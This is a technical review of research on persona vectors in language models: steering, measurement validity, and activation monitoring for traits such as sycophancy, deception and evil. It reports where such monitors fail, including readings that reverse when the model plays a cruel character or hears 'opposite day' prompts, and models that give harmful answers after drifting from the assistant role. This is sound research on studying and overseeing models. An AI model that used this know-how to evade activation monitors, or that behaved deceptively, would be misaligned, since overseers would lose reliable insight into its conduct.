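A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points. It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other loses more than 20 points, and destructive if both lose more than 20.

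| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Both steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

Only 37% of the trait pairs combined as they would if the directions were independent controls. Some traits, such as sombreness and humour, are hard to combine in any text. But the destructive pairs include evil with sarcasm and evil with anger, which could easily coexist in a fictional villain.

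The vectors in destructive pairs were also more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones. Similar vectors may do damage because they reinforce each other and push the activations too far. Replacing the second vector with a random one would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the push.

### How behaviour responds to stronger steering

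Adding αv to an activation, where α is the steering strength, raises the activation's projection onto v by α times the length of v. Equal increases in α therefore raise the projection at that layer by equal amounts, and researchers can test whether they also change behaviour by equal amounts.

Feng and colleagues measured the effects of steering with the BFI-44, a 44-item questionnaire for the Big Five. People answer it by describing themselves, but models' descriptions of themselves often differ from how they behave. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o turn the items into scenarios and GPT-4.1-mini rate the steered model's responses on a five-point scale. As the steering strength rose from −1 to 2, most scores rose almost linearly, with correlations above 0.9. The exception was dependability, which levelled off, probably because the unsteered model was already very dependable.

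Combinations of vectors also had the expected effects on questionnaire scores. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together produced high scores for both Extraversion and Agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept Extraversion high and lowered Agreeableness.

The response looks much less linear in the trait scores from 0 to 100 that Feng and colleagues collected for the same vectors:

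| Trait | Strength −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Carelessness gains 2 points in the first step, 81 in the second and 12 in the third. The four scores still correlate 0.93 with steering strength, so a correlation above 0.9 is weak evidence of a straight line. The questionnaire may also smooth out sudden changes by averaging over scenarios in which the trait appears at different strengths. For most traits, a higher projection went with more of the trait, but the same increase in projection could come with a large change in behaviour or almost none.

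The effect also varies between responses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* has detailed records for 22 of its traits. Among responses steered in the same way, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 12.2 points at strength 0 and 16.9 at strength 2.5. Steering at the same strength evidently changed some responses far more than others.

Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect of steering Qwen toward self-interest to safety training. But steering Llama 3 8B toward the same pole earned an average of 4.75 out of 5 on PersonalityBench, so the weak effect may be specific to Qwen or to their test method.

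### Choices in economic games

Ratings of text do not show whether steering changes what a model does or only how it sounds. Sun and Zhang recorded Qwen2.5-7B's decisions in their economic games as well as its explanations. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector added at strength 3.

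The model's explanations also changed. The word "utility" appeared an average of 1.5 times per response at strength −3 and 0.02 times at strength 3, while "kind" never appeared at strength −3 and appeared 1.1 times per response at strength 3. The dollar amounts are strong evidence that the altruism vector influences the model's choices as well as its wording.

Subtracting the vector worked less well. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but below that it offered more again, both in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. This fits Sun and Zhang's suggestion that selfishness has a separate direction. But the steering may also have disrupted the model, because strong steering in either direction made its responses less coherent. Its choices sometimes contradicted its reasoning, and it occasionally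 switched between English and Chinese. Under both explanations, moving from −2 to −5 lowers the altruism reading further while the model becomes more generous.

Steering the model with the forgiveness vector made its choices less forgiving in the trust game and two other games. In one of those two, the model could pay $5 to fine a player $15 for taking more than a fair share. In the other, it chose a partner based on the candidates' records.

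Sun and Zhang also tested the vectors for how altruistic and forgiving the model expects others to be. When the model was asked to predict the other player's behaviour, these vectors changed its predictions more than the vectors for its own altruism and forgiveness did. The effect of steering therefore depends on whose behaviour the vector describes, which would be hard to explain as general disruption.

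### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Suppose that a vector passes every test so far. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents the trait along that direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that this does not follow, because many other vectors would have passed as well. The argument goes as follows:

1. Small pushes have roughly proportional effects on the output. Before choosing a token, the model gives every possible token a score. If o is the list of scores without steering, steering changes it to approximately o + αJv. Here J, the Jacobian, is a table showing how much each score changes when each number in the activation changes.
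2. The later layers ignore some directions. There is at least one vector u for which Ju = 0, so pushing along u leaves the scores unchanged.
3. Adding u to the persona vector therefore makes no difference to steering, since J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.
4. The same is true of any multiple of u. Infinitely many vectors, pointing in different directions, steer the model in the same way, and no test of its behaviour can single out v.

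Two vectors can have the same effect in steering and still give different measurements. Suppose each activation has two components and the output depends only on the first. Steering with (1, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (1, 5). If two responses have activations (3, 0) and (0, 5), their projections onto (1, 0) are 3 and 0, but their projections onto (1, 5) are 0.6 and 4.9, so the two vectors rank the responses in opposite orders.

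The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A language model has more possible tokens than numbers in an activation, so every direction may have some effect on the output. The table J also changes from prompt to prompt, and the argument works only if there is a single direction that has no effect on the output for any prompt.

As support, the paper reports how activations varied over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions, depending on the layer, and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, along 116 to 139 of 2,048. However, the later layers might still respond to a push along a direction in which activations rarely vary, and the paper acknowledges that it did not verify the connection.

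Such directions are also harmless for measurement. If activations never vary along u, adding u to a persona vector shifts every reading by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Directions along which activations vary a lot without affecting the trait, like the second number in the example, would distort the readings.

The paper also compared the effects of different vectors on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. It steered the models with random vectors at right angles to each persona vector and scored the responses with text classifiers. It reported differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

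A second experiment compared each persona vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d stayed below 0.27 for every trait. The lowest similarity, for sentiment in Llama, means the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. Such results are informative only if both vectors clearly change the behaviour, since two vectors with no effect would also give a low d.

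Other results fit the argument less well. In a repeat of the first comparison with several kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but more variance makes d smaller for a given difference in averages.

The token scores test more directly whether the model responds to a random vector at right angles to the persona vector. Adding such a vector, with the same length as the persona vector, changed the scores 54% to 84% as much as steering with the persona vector did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen.

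The paper instead emphasizes that these changes were only 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the difference between steering with the persona vector and steering with an unrelated random one. But geometry alone would predict a ratio of about 0.71, because adding a vector of equal length at right angles moves the persona vector by one length, while an unrelated vector of that length is about √2 lengths away from it. All five ratios for Qwen were close to this prediction, between 0.67 and 0.73, so they are not evidence that the model ignores anything.

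The experiments suggest that vectors can affect individual tokens differently and still receive similar ratings for a trait. This undermines the inference that a successful steering vector must be the model's own representation of the trait. Steering can still be useful in practice, as the paper says, and a vector's readings can still be checked directly against behaviour.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out the converse problem, that one vector can correspond to several mixtures of concepts. This happens when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. With two dimensions and concepts at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (1, 1) could stand for the third concept alone or for the first two together. Further steering might help under one mixture and hurt under the other, so the vector alone does not determine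 the effect of steering.

### Why a good lever can be a poor gauge

A vector that reliably steers a trait may still be a poor measure of it. The effect of steering depends on how later layers process the added vector, while a measurement depends on how the prompt and earlier layers shaped the activation. For example, adding a sycophancy vector may reliably produce flattery even if, in ordinary conversations, activations move along that direction mainly because responses are longer or more cheerful.

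Steering experiments also change activations by large amounts. A strength of 2.5 moves them by 2.5 times the average difference between the two groups of responses used to extract the vector. A vector that works at this strength may still be too crude to distinguish slightly sycophantic responses from ordinary ones.

Information that researchers can read from activations may be useless for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested five kinds of factual knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. At layer 15, researchers could read all five with a nonlinear probe, with scores above 0.7, but steering had no effect. A failed steering test therefore does not show that the information is absent, although a projection is simpler than this probe and might not have detected it.

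Successful steering is still some evidence that a vector captures something consistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when the activation difference between the two examples in a pair pointed in a similar direction across pairs. A vector averaged from such pairs should also be more stable, as a good measure needs to be. But the differences may be similar because the pairs share a style as well as a trait. Researchers can check this only by comparing the vector's readings with the model's behaviour in unsteered responses.

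## How well projections track behaviour across prompts, personas and datasets

Anthropic compared projections with unsteered behaviour when it introduced persona vectors. Later studies have tried the same idea, or a similar one, on new datasets, on models playing other characters, and in long conversations.

### When the prompt asks for the trait

Anthropic wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging to encouraging one of three traits (evil, sycophancy or hallucination) and combined them with different user questions. For each combination, it recorded the projection before the model began its response and compared it with how strongly the response showed the trait. For all three traits, projections were higher for prompts that led the model to show the trait.

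The activations were read before the model began its response, so they must have contained some information about what the model was going to do. A monitor that reads activations at this point could block a response before the user sees it.

However, the system prompts encouraged or discouraged these traits, so anyone who read the prompts could have made a similar prediction without the activations. A high projection might also reflect the instruction itself, since the vectors came from responses to similar instructions. And prompts at the two ends of the range tend to produce very different responses, which even a rough measure can tell apart.

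Monitoring is most useful when nobody has asked for the trait, such as when a model gradually starts flattering a user who keeps sharing poems. Responses are then likely to differ less, and the prompt offers fewer clues. A harder version of Anthropic's test would add a text-only baseline by having another language model read the prompt and predict the trait score. If its predictions were as accurate as the projections, reading the activations would have added nothing.

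*Neural Transparency* compared projections with the trait level requested in the system prompt, not with the chatbot's behaviour, which is an easier criterion than Anthropic's. This makes its weakest result, for hallucination, hard to interpret. A small model may be unable to hallucinate at level 3 on request. If it behaved the same way when asked for levels 2 and 4, even an accurate measure of its behaviour would not match the requested levels.

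The same gap affects the paper's conclusion that people misjudge the chatbots they design. Eighty participants each wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show each trait. Their predictions differed from the projections for 11 of the 15 traits that the study could analyse. The paper treats the projections as correct, but if they were wrong, some participants may have been right. The study saved the participants' conversations with their chatbots, so scoring those conversations for each trait could help show whether the predictions or the projections were more accurate.

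Sun and Zhang compared projections with a judge's ratings of behaviour. They sampled 50 responses per game under eleven conditions: five instructions to be altruistic, five to be self-interested, and no instruction. Within a game, the altruistic instructions raised both the ratings and the projections. Across games, those in which altruistic instructions produced the highest-rated responses also produced the largest projections. This second pattern is less open to the objection about instructions, because every game used the same ones. But it rests on averages from only six games, and the projections came from the finished responses that the judge rated.

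### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Using a range of prompts can also make projections and trait scores correlate strongly overall, even when they are uncorrelated among responses to the same prompt. Suppose three system prompts respectively discourage a trait, leave it open and encourage it, and the model gives four responses to each. The average projections for the three prompts are 0, 5 and 10, and the average trait scores are 5, 50 and 95. Each response's projection is 1 above or below its prompt's average, and its score is 5 above or below, with every combination occurring once for each prompt.

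| System prompt | Projections | Trait scores | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourages the trait | −1 or 1 | 0 or 10 | 0 |
| Leaves it open | 4 or 6 | 45 or 55 | 0 |
| Encourages the trait | 9 or 11 | 90 or 100 | 0 |

When a researcher pools all twelve responses, the covariance between projections and scores is 150, and all of it comes from differences between the prompts. The variances are 17.67 for the projections and 1,375 for the scores, so the pooled correlation is

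r = 150 / √(17.67 × 1,375) ≈ 0.96.

To find the within-prompt correlation, the researcher subtracts each prompt's average projection and average score from those of its responses, then correlates the remainders. These are 1 or −1 for the projections and 5 or −5 for the scores, in every combination, so the correlation is 0.

A company that deploys a chatbot with the second prompt would see only responses from the middle row. Among these, a response with a projection of 6 would be no more likely to score 55 than one with a projection of 4. The pooled correlation of 0.96 would be accurate, but it would describe how well the vector separates the three prompts, which the company can already tell apart by reading them.

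Anthropic's announcement gives neither a pooled nor a within-prompt correlation. Sun and Zhang report averages for each type of instruction and each game. *Neural Transparency* takes a single reading at the end of each system prompt, so every response under that prompt gets the same prediction, which rules out a within-prompt correlation. None of these results shows that projections can distinguish a chatbot's more sycophantic responses from its less sycophantic ones when its instructions stay the same.

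Within-prompt correlations can be low even when the projection is a good measure of the trait. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt and question can produce a flattering response one time and a frank one the next. A projection taken before the response begins is identical in both cases, so it can at best predict the average. The correlation will also be low if the responses hardly differ. For example, if a prompt discourages evil so effectively that every response scores 0, there is no variation for even a perfect measure to predict.

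Pooling responses across prompts can also understate how well a vector tracks a trait. This can happen when shorter prompts give larger projections, as they did in *Neural Transparency*. For example, two responses to a short prompt might have projections of 6 and 8 and trait scores of 20 and 40, while two responses to a long prompt have projections of 2 and 4 and the same scores. The projections rank the responses correctly within each prompt, but the pooled correlation is only 0.45. A monitor that flags any projection above 5 would flag both responses to the short prompt, including the one that scored 20, and miss the response to the long prompt that scored 40. It would need a separate threshold for each prompt.

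### Transfer to other datasets

A direction may work on one set of conversations because of features that other conversations lack. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested how well directions for deception and sycophancy transfer to ten existing datasets, five for each behaviour. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2-3B.

Mahadik and Skapars derived their directions from characters rather than from prompts that contrast a single trait with its absence. For deception, the model answered questions as eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and as seven honest ones, including a whistleblower and a fact-checker. For sycophancy, it played five characters such as a yes-man and a flatterer, and five such as a critic and a blunt adviser. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the activations at layer 14 over each character's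 responses. From these averages they computed two directions for each behaviour. The contrast direction was the average for the deceptive or sycophantic characters minus the average for their opposites. The first principal component was the direction along which the characters differed most, whatever the reason.

Characters differ in many traits at once. A whistleblower is brave as well as honest, and a people-pleaser is probably warmer than a critic. If most of the sycophantic characters are warm, warmth will be part of the sycophancy direction. The results are therefore indirect evidence about ordinary persona vectors, which have similar problems but come from a narrower contrast.

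In the first test, the researchers projected responses from the ten datasets onto these directions without further training. They measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The contrast direction and the first principal component transferred best. Mahadik and Skapars plot the AUROC for each dataset and describe the transfer as "non-trivial", which is compatible with many errors.

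Still, any transfer is notable because the deception direction was built from such a narrow set of questions. All ten were about omissions, such as whether to mention serious risks that a favourable summary had left out. The test datasets included role-playing scenarios and conversational games. If the direction had captured only the subject of business reports and missing facts, it should have been useless on most of these datasets.

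The same reading can mean different things in different datasets, even if the AUROC is good in each. AUROC depends only on how a measure ranks the responses within one dataset, so adding 10 to every reading would leave it unchanged. A direction could rank responses well in both a role-playing dataset and a game dataset even if honest responses in the first had higher readings than deceptive ones in the second. As with long and short system prompts, no single threshold would then work for both.

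The second test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. A probe's advantage over a persona vector is that it learns from real examples of the behaviour, but it can also learn accidental features of its training data. Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Some probes received the full activations, and others received only each response's projections onto the first three principal components of the characters.

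For most pairs of datasets, probes trained on one and tested on the other did better with the three numbers than with the full activations. The gains were largest where the full probes had transferred poorly. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the probes with three numbers sometimes did worse. This suggests that the full activations contain cues that improve predictions within one dataset but worsen them on others, and that the projection removes many of these cues along with some useful information.

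Part of the improvement could come from giving the probe fewer inputs. The training sets contained between 84 and 599 examples, so a probe with thousands of inputs could easily learn patterns that held by chance. Mahadik and Skapars compared the persona components with a random direction and with the principal components of each dataset, which also reduce the number of inputs. They conclude that persona vectors provide a "useful inductive bias", meaning that they helpfully restrict what a probe can learn.

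Some of the comparisons are very uncertain because their test sets were small. The deception test sets had 40 to 201 examples, but the sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40. Random scores would give an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.13 on 22 examples, half of them sycophantic, and about 0.04 on 201. An AUROC of 0.65 could therefore easily be luck on the smallest dataset, but on the largest it would be strong evidence that the measure does better than chance.

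The sycophancy datasets also fell into two clusters. Probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, although using the persona components improved transfer between clusters. The deception datasets did not divide this way. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect distinct states of the model or result from how they constructed the axis. The construction of the axis cannot fully explain the clusters, because they also appeared with probes trained on the full activations, which did not use the axis.

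The clusters might instead correspond to different behaviours. Three of the datasets concern validating users, being indirect with them and accepting how they frame a problem, rather than agreeing with false claims. Differences in format could also explain the clusters, since those three datasets come from the same benchmark. If behaviour is the cause, a single sycophancy score could be misleading, because a vector extracted from one kind of sycophancy might pass every test on that kind and fail to detect the other.

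### The same trait in another character

Researchers usually extract persona vectors while the model is in its default role as a helpful assistant, adding only an instruction to show or suppress the trait. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the vector for a given trait, such as assertiveness, depends substantially on which character the model is playing during extraction. The more the vectors differed, the more the model's behaviour under steering and the performance of probes differed. The paper concludes that monitoring may become less accurate as a model moves away from its assistant role, which is when accurate monitoring matters most.

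The finding has at least two possible explanations. The model may represent assertiveness differently when it plays different characters, or it may represent the trait in the same way while the characters express it differently, since an assertive judge and an assertive teenager use different words. In the second case, the extraction would subtract different styles and so produce different vectors. The practical problem is similar in both cases, because a vector extracted from the assistant would include the assistant's style and might miss the teenager's.

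Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, provide evidence that characters do share some representations. They measured a model's preferences from its choices instead of a judge's ratings. They repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it choose one. From these choices they scored 6,000 tasks, with higher scores for tasks the model tended to pick. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of each task prompt. The probe's weights form a direction that the paper calls the preference vector.

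On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores. The correlation was still 0.83 when the researchers tested the probe on topics left out of its training, one at a time. They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text's content into a list of numbers. This probe was less accurate, so the activations contained information about the model's preferences that the encoder did not recover from the task descriptions.

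The researchers had Gemma play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man called Damien Kross. Kross's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, so a probe that only predicted the assistant's preferences would have done worse than guessing. When the researchers applied the assistant's probe to activations from Gemma playing Kross, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with Kross's preferences, so the probe had evidently captured something that the two characters share. They also trained a probe on each character and tested it on each of the others. In all 42 combinations, the probe's predictions were closer to the test character's preferences than the training character's preferences were.

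The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas". The revised paper claims only that "some preference information" transfers, and its results fit this wording better. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. The average correlation across the 42 combinations was about 0.44, which accounts for about 19% of the variation.

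The probes were also biased toward the character that supplied their training data. Across the 30 combinations that did not involve the assistant, the predictions correlated 0.67 on average with the preferences of the training character and only 0.43 with those of the character being measured. If the mathematician's probe gives a high reading for a task while the model is playing the slacker, the reading is better evidence of what the mathematician would choose than of what the slacker would. With 2,000 tasks in total, training on four characters instead of one raised the average correlation for a new character from 0.49 to 0.71. Researchers could try the same remedy for persona vectors by extracting each trait from several characters and averaging the results.

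These results also show that vectors can point in very different directions and still give related readings. The average cosine similarity between the seven characters' probe directions was only 0.09, and the highest was 0.31. Gilg and colleagues explain that many different sets of weights can pick up the same information, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Low similarity between two characters' assertiveness vectors is therefore weak evidence that the vectors measure different things. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that probes also differ in accuracy, which is more important.

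A shared direction can still change meaning when the model plays a different character. Gilg and colleagues wrote responses that complied with 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless requests on the same topics. They placed these responses in conversations where Gemma was the assistant and in conversations where it was Kross, then compared the readings. The table gives the average reading for harmful responses minus the average for harmless ones.

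| Probe | Gemma as the assistant | Gemma as Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Trained on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

A measure of preference should reverse as it does in the first row, because Kross prefers harmful tasks. But someone who tested the direction only on the assistant might have concluded that low readings indicate harmful content. That conclusion would have been correct in nearly every test, yet a detector based on it would have flagged harmless content instead of harmful content once the model adopted Kross's character. A persona vector for evil could fail in the same way if it partly represented what the current character disapproves of.

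The reversal did not appear in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, where the difference moved toward zero without changing sign. The same happened in both models when the researchers took the reading at the end of the user's request.

Most of these experiments describe each character in a long prompt, so they still depend on instructions. Gilg and colleagues tested a much smaller change. They wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed only one sentence in each, for example from a fascination with talks about AI to a dislike of them. They compared the readings for 50 tasks under the two versions. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task related to the changed sentence had the largest shift in the expected direction. The same design would suit persona vectors, because the two prompts barely differ in length, tone or topic.

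Transfer was less consistent when the character came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the default assistant predicted the preferences of all eleven fine-tuned characters better than the assistant's own preferences did. But when Qwen-3.5-122B was fine-tuned into a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. A probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71 on the sadist's own preferences, so the activations did contain information about them, but along a different direction from the one that worked for the assistant.

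### Readings in long conversations

A model can also take on a new role during a conversation, without an instruction at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), using directions for factuality and ethics in Gemma 3 27B. They looked for directions that separate two groups of activations, which is similar to how persona vectors are found, though these directions are not persona vectors.

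They gave the model yes-or-no questions followed by each of the two possible answers and trained a linear probe to separate the factual answers from the false ones. To summarise how well the direction worked, they used a margin. If φ(q, a⁺) is the reading for the factual answer to question q and φ(q, a⁻) is the reading for the false answer, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where the sum runs over all the questions. A factual answer with a reading of 3 and a false one with a reading of −2 contribute 5. If the readings later become −1 and 2, they contribute −3, and the direction has begun to label the false answer as the factual one.

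The margin became negative after a simple prompt in which Lampinen and colleagues announced that it was "opposite day" and included a couple of examples of reversed answers. The ethics direction reversed too. The researchers suspected that the original factuality direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new factuality probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that it would have to work in both.

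The improved direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Over these conversations, the margin became negative on questions about the topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. It stayed roughly the same on general science questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Replaying a script from another model also produced the effect, so Gemma did not need to have written its side of the conversation. The effect was much weaker when the context contained a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story.

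A developer might check a persona vector during long conversations by inserting standard test questions and comparing the projections with trait scores. If persona vectors behave like the factuality direction, which stayed stable on general questions, the vector could pass this check and still give reversed readings on the subject under discussion. Questions about that subject would make a better check, but a harder one, because the right questions differ in each conversation.

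Lu and colleagues tracked projections through conversations on a larger scale. Their Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average for all the roles the model can play. A high projection means the model is close to its usual assistant character, while a low one means it has moved toward some other character but does not show which one.

Three frontier models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. In conversations about coding and writing, the average projection stayed within the assistant's usual range. It fell much further when the simulated user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or philosophical questions about AI. The pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users, so it is unlikely to be specific to one pairing.

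Lu and colleagues found that a response's projection depended mainly on the latest user message, rather than moving a little further from its starting point with each turn, as the word "drift" suggests. They used a text encoder to represent each user message and tried to predict the projection of the response that followed. The message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the projections, but only 10% of the variation in how much the projection changed from the previous response. The average projection fell partly because the users' messages became more personal or philosophical as the conversations went on.

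This makes the projection look more like a measure of a state than of a trait. It also means that a monitor could reproduce much of the reading from the user's messages alone. The remaining 23% to 47% of the variation may be information available only from the activations, or it may be noise. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether it predicts harmful behaviour.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the projection itself predicts harm. They gave each model a role and an ordinary question, recorded the projection of its response, and then asked a harmful question. They used 275 roles, 10 first questions and 440 harmful questions, which gave 1.21 million combinations. The projection came from the first response, which was on an unrelated subject, and the judge rated only the answer to the harmful question. The further the first response was from the assistant, the more often the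 model answered the harmful questions harmfully, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52.

That correlation accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful responses. It also has the same weakness as the three-prompt example. Because it pools many roles, it mostly reflects differences between them and may not hold among responses by one character. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the demon gave harmful responses more often. Distance from the assistant measures how unusual the model's character is, and unusual characters can be good or bad. Readings at the assistant end were more informative, since harmful responses very rarely followed them.

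## Whether each direction measures one trait

Two persona vectors that point in nearly the same direction usually have poor discriminant validity. Suppose that at some layer a model's ordinary responses average (0, 0), its malicious responses average (4, 3) and its dishonest ones average (3, 4). The persona vectors for malice and dishonesty are then (4, 3) and (3, 4). Both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

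A typical malicious response projects to 5 on the malice vector and 4.8 on the dishonesty vector. For a typical dishonest response, the readings are 4.8 and 5. A malice reading of 4.8 therefore doesn't show whether the model is being malicious or only dishonest. Comparing the two readings would help in principle, but they differ by only 0.2, which ordinary variation between responses could easily hide. If the dishonest responses had averaged (−3, 4) instead, the vectors would be at right angles, and a typical malicious response would project to 5 on the malice vector and 0 on the dishonesty vector.

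### How much trait vectors overlap

Vectors for different traits often overlap. Among the vectors Feng and colleagues extracted for the Big Five, the cosine similarity was 0.751 between calm and dependable, 0.635 between outgoing and careless, and −0.714 between calm and careless. At a similarity of 0.751, moving an activation by 10 units along the calm vector raises its projection onto the dependable vector by about 7.5, whether or not the response is any more dependable. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports smaller overlaps between whole Big Five dimensions. Its agreeableness vector had similarities of 0.373 with openness, 0.334 with conscientiousness and −0.554 with neuroticism.

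Some researchers deal with overlap by dropping traits. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, began with nine candidate traits in Qwen3-8B and kept three (sycophantic, evil and dishonest) that they call "approximately linearly independent". The main text gives no similarities or cutoff, and even two vectors with a similarity of 0.96 are linearly independent in the strict sense. If the researchers mean that the three vectors were close to right angles, evil and dishonesty were easier to separate in this model than in the example above. But overlap was evidently common, since they dropped the other six traits.

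A low similarity between two vectors doesn't guarantee that they measure different things, as the preference probes of Gilg and colleagues showed. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered Gemma and Qwen models with vectors for critical roles. These achieved 68% to 98% of the effect of an ordinary sycophancy vector, although their similarities with it were all between -0.17 and 0.17. Even vectors at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), give the same readings if a model's responses have activations of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Discriminant validity therefore depends on how activations vary in real responses as well as on the angle between the vectors.

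### Three components of empathy

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, looked for overlap within a single trait, empathy. They used EPITOME, a framework that scores supportive replies from 0 to 2 on each of three components. Emotional reactions express warmth or concern, interpretations convey an understanding of the person's situation, and explorations ask about it. For each component, they ran 100 human-written replies that showed it and 100 that did not through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they recorded the activations at the last token of each reply and took the difference between the two groups' averages.

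They then tried to remove what the vectors shared by subtracting from each vector the part that lay along the other two. The table gives the cosine similarities at layer 15 before and after this step.

| Pair of vectors | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions and explorations | 0.08 → 0.06 | 0.13 → 0.03 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.29 → 0.29 | −0.32 → 0.30 | −0.25 → 0.24 |
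| Explorations and interpretations | −0.45 → 0.45 | −0.46 → 0.45 | −0.53 → 0.53 |

The "before" values show that the components are not independent. The directions for explorations and interpretations are partly opposed in all three models, so a reply with more questions may score lower on understanding even if it conveys just as much understanding.

The changes of sign follow from arithmetic, so they are not a finding about the models. Removing from each of two vectors the part that lies along the other always reverses the sign of their similarity and leaves its size unchanged. In the earlier example, the malice and dishonesty vectors become (1.12, −0.84) and (−0.84, 1.12), and their similarity changes from 0.96 to −0.96. The formula for three vectors is longer, but it gives all the "after" values in the table from the "before" values, to within rounding.

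Removing the overlap from only one of the vectors is more useful for measurement. The trimmed malice vector is at right angles to the original dishonesty vector, so a typical dishonest response scores 0 for malice. But a typical malicious response scores only 1.4 instead of 5, so random variation will obscure it more easily.

When Ha and colleagues added each vector at strength 1, the score for its own component rose in every model, by 0.08 to 0.12 for emotional reactions, 0.05 to 0.57 for explorations and 0.16 to 0.35 for interpretations. But each model had a vector that affected another component more than its own. In Llama, the emotional-reactions vector lowered interpretations by 0.15 while raising emotional reactions by only 0.08. In Qwen, the emotional-reactions vector raised explorations slightly more than emotional reactions. In Mistral, the explorations vector lowered interpretations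 by about twice as much as it raised explorations. Changes in different components are only roughly comparable, because the classifiers for explorations and interpretations gave almost every reply either 0 or 2.

The researchers repeated the steering in Llama with the trimmed vectors, scaled back to their original lengths. The emotional-reactions vector kept its full effect, the explorations vector kept 84% of its effect and the interpretations vector kept 50%. Trimming had shortened the interpretations vector by only 14%, so the small part it shared with the others contributed a lot to its effect.

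Much of the overlap may have come from the choice of replies. If replies with explorations tend to contain fewer interpretations, the explorations vector will partly represent the absence of interpretations. In a further test on Llama, Ha and colleagues matched replies with and without each component so that both groups had identical scores on the other two components. The similarity between emotional reactions and interpretations went from −0.395 to −0.124, and that between explorations and interpretations went from −0.406 to −0.137. Matching removed about two-thirds of the overlap, and each vector still raised its own component. This was a single run with no error estimates for the similarities, but the method would be easy to apply to persona vectors. For example, researchers could match malicious and harmless responses on their dishonesty scores before averaging them.

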